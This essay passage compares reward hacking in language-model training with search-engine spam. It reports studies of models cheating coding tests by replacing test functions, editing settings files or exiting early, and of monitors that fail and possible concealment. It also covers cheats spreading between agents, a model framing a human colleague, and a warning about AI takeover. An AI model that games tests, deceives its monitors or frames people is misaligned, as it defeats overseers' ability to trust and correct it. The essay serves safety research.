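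In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tested what happens when detection is imperfect. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could replace the function that ran the tests. With no remedy, the model cheated 79% of the time. They compared two remedies, penalising the responses that a monitor flagged and leaving those responses out of training (screening). With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

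Penalties also worked better than screening when the monitor was poor. A language model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85–95% of the cheating, and penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection. With screening, the model ended up cheating in two of the three runs. Screening removes the reward for a cheat but doesn't discourage similar behaviour, such as replacing the test function while also giving a correct answer. However, penalties punish honest work when the monitor raises a false alarm, so an inaccurate monitor reduced performance more with penalties than with screening. This supports the fourth prediction, that patches hurt honest work, but mainly for patches that mistake honest work for cheating.

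In the runs that went wrong, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of them, the responses grew much longer, and the judge was worse at assessing long responses. That looks like concealment, though there were too few such runs to be sure.

Inoculation gave only modest protection in this benchmark, and the results varied widely between runs. The most protective prompt described the loophole exactly. The prompt in *Countdown-Code* did too, and cheating there almost disappeared once the researchers removed the prompt. But a developer who can describe a loophole that precisely can often close it instead. Inoculation is probably more useful for limiting the damage from loopholes that nobody has found, which Anthropic tested, as did Jose and Stastny.

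### How many attempts a policy gets

A spammer changes a page, waits for the search engine to fetch and rank it again, and then has to guess why its position moved. In *Steering RL Training*, each run produced 256 responses per step for 200 steps, or 51,200 scored attempts, in about three hours on four GPUs. At that pace a policy would make about 400,000 attempts a day. Spammers as a group publish far more pages than that, judging by the 25 billion spam pages Google said it found daily in 2019. But most of those pages are probably copies of known tricks, and spammers don't receive a score for any of them.

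This volume makes rare behaviour easy to find. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of responses. At that rate, 80 steps would contain about 18 attempts, and in every run without a remedy the model had discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. But an exploit that the starting model produces once in a million responses would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in a run of this size. Larger runs will reveal exploits that smaller ones miss, so a reward that survived a small trial may fail at full scale.

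The developer has a record of every attempt and its score, whereas most search engines have no such record of a spammer's experiments. The developer can search that record for sudden changes in what earns the reward, as the Qwen team did when it updated its monitor during training.

### How exploits spread

Spammers copy one another's tricks, but each still has to learn and set up the trick, whereas a model can pick one up from its training data. The Qwen model trained on o4-mini's contaminated examples cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, as in those examples. A smaller model that discovered cheating on its own changed the target number instead.

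OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a habit of mentioning goblins spread from the "Nerdy" reward model through released products. The reward model scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in its other responses.

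The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when that prompt was absent. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the data it used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Reusing a model's outputs as training examples can create a loop, because the next model shows the habit more readily and supplies more examples of it.

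OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product for the model to avoid the subject. A developer can retrain a model, but is less free to do so when an expensive run is already under way.

Cheating can also spread between models without any training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, researchers took two small open models that had learned to cheat and showed their code to other models as examples from a teammate. The code came from different tasks, so the receiving models couldn't simply copy an answer. With ten examples, they cheated at these rates:

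| Receiving model | After seeing the settings-file cheat | After seeing the early-exit cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The settings file probably spread more easily because it looks like an ordinary part of a test setup. GPT-5.5's low rate is less reassuring than it seems, because the model used the settings-file cheat 24.9% of the time on tasks where its first attempt failed and it received the error report.

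The paper also works out when cheating will grow as one model passes code to the next. Suppose each model sees $k$ examples that passed the tests. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheating example, and $u_0$ the chance that it passes with no such example. While cheating is rare, each handover multiplies its share of the passing code by

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

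With five examples and a 10% chance of copying the cheat, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25 if the model normally passes 40% of tasks, so cheating grows. If it passes 80%, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.63 and cheating dies out, because honest solutions displace the cheating ones. In some chains on hard tasks, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro grew after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

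Separate code reviewers blocked most of the cheating, but the strictest also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheating when told that the code had passed the tests. Cheating that spreads through shared text should stop spreading once the text is deleted, unless a developer has already used the code as training data.

### How much cheating each side can tolerate

Search still works when some of the results are spam. Most people who land on a bad page go back and try another. Some lose money to a scam, but one person's bad result doesn't make the next person's search worse.

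The argument that training can't tolerate a similar residue of cheating starts from evidence that a little cheating can lead to much more. In *Countdown-Code*, a set of examples in which 1.2% cheated led to a model that cheated on over 96% of problems. In Anthropic's study, cheating on code also led to sabotage elsewhere. Rogero argues that no remedy so far will hold up as capabilities grow rapidly, and that models blocked from one way of cheating often escalate to more serious ones.

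Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that training AI systems to score well on proxies, rather than to do what people want, could end with those systems taking control from people. This is his judgement, and the experiments on small models can't confirm or refute it.

However, cheating doesn't always make a model behave worse in general. Golechha and colleagues got consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, and misalignment increased very little in the largest model when they described the cheats in the prompt. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models cheated without becoming broadly misaligned. The goblins were in a released product for months and mostly annoyed people.

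These results are encouraging on average, but there were some bad cases. In one test, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One of Golechha and colleagues' small models, after learning about the cheats from documents, framed the colleague 65% of the time. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that larger models might show more misalignment, since their small models may not associate cheating with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does.

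A small, stable amount of cheating may be harder to maintain in training than in search. Most of the runs in *Steering RL Training* ended with either almost no cheating or 40–60%, with few in between, which is evidence against the fifth prediction, that the contest settles at a tolerated level. This pattern would happen if cheating spreads when it gets more reward than honest work and dies out when it gets less. A developer can therefore probably tolerate occasional cheating during training if it gets less reward than honest work, but should worry about even a small amount that gets more. After training, the tolerable rate depends on what the model can do, and a rate that would be harmless in a chatbot could be far too high in an agent with access to other people's systems.
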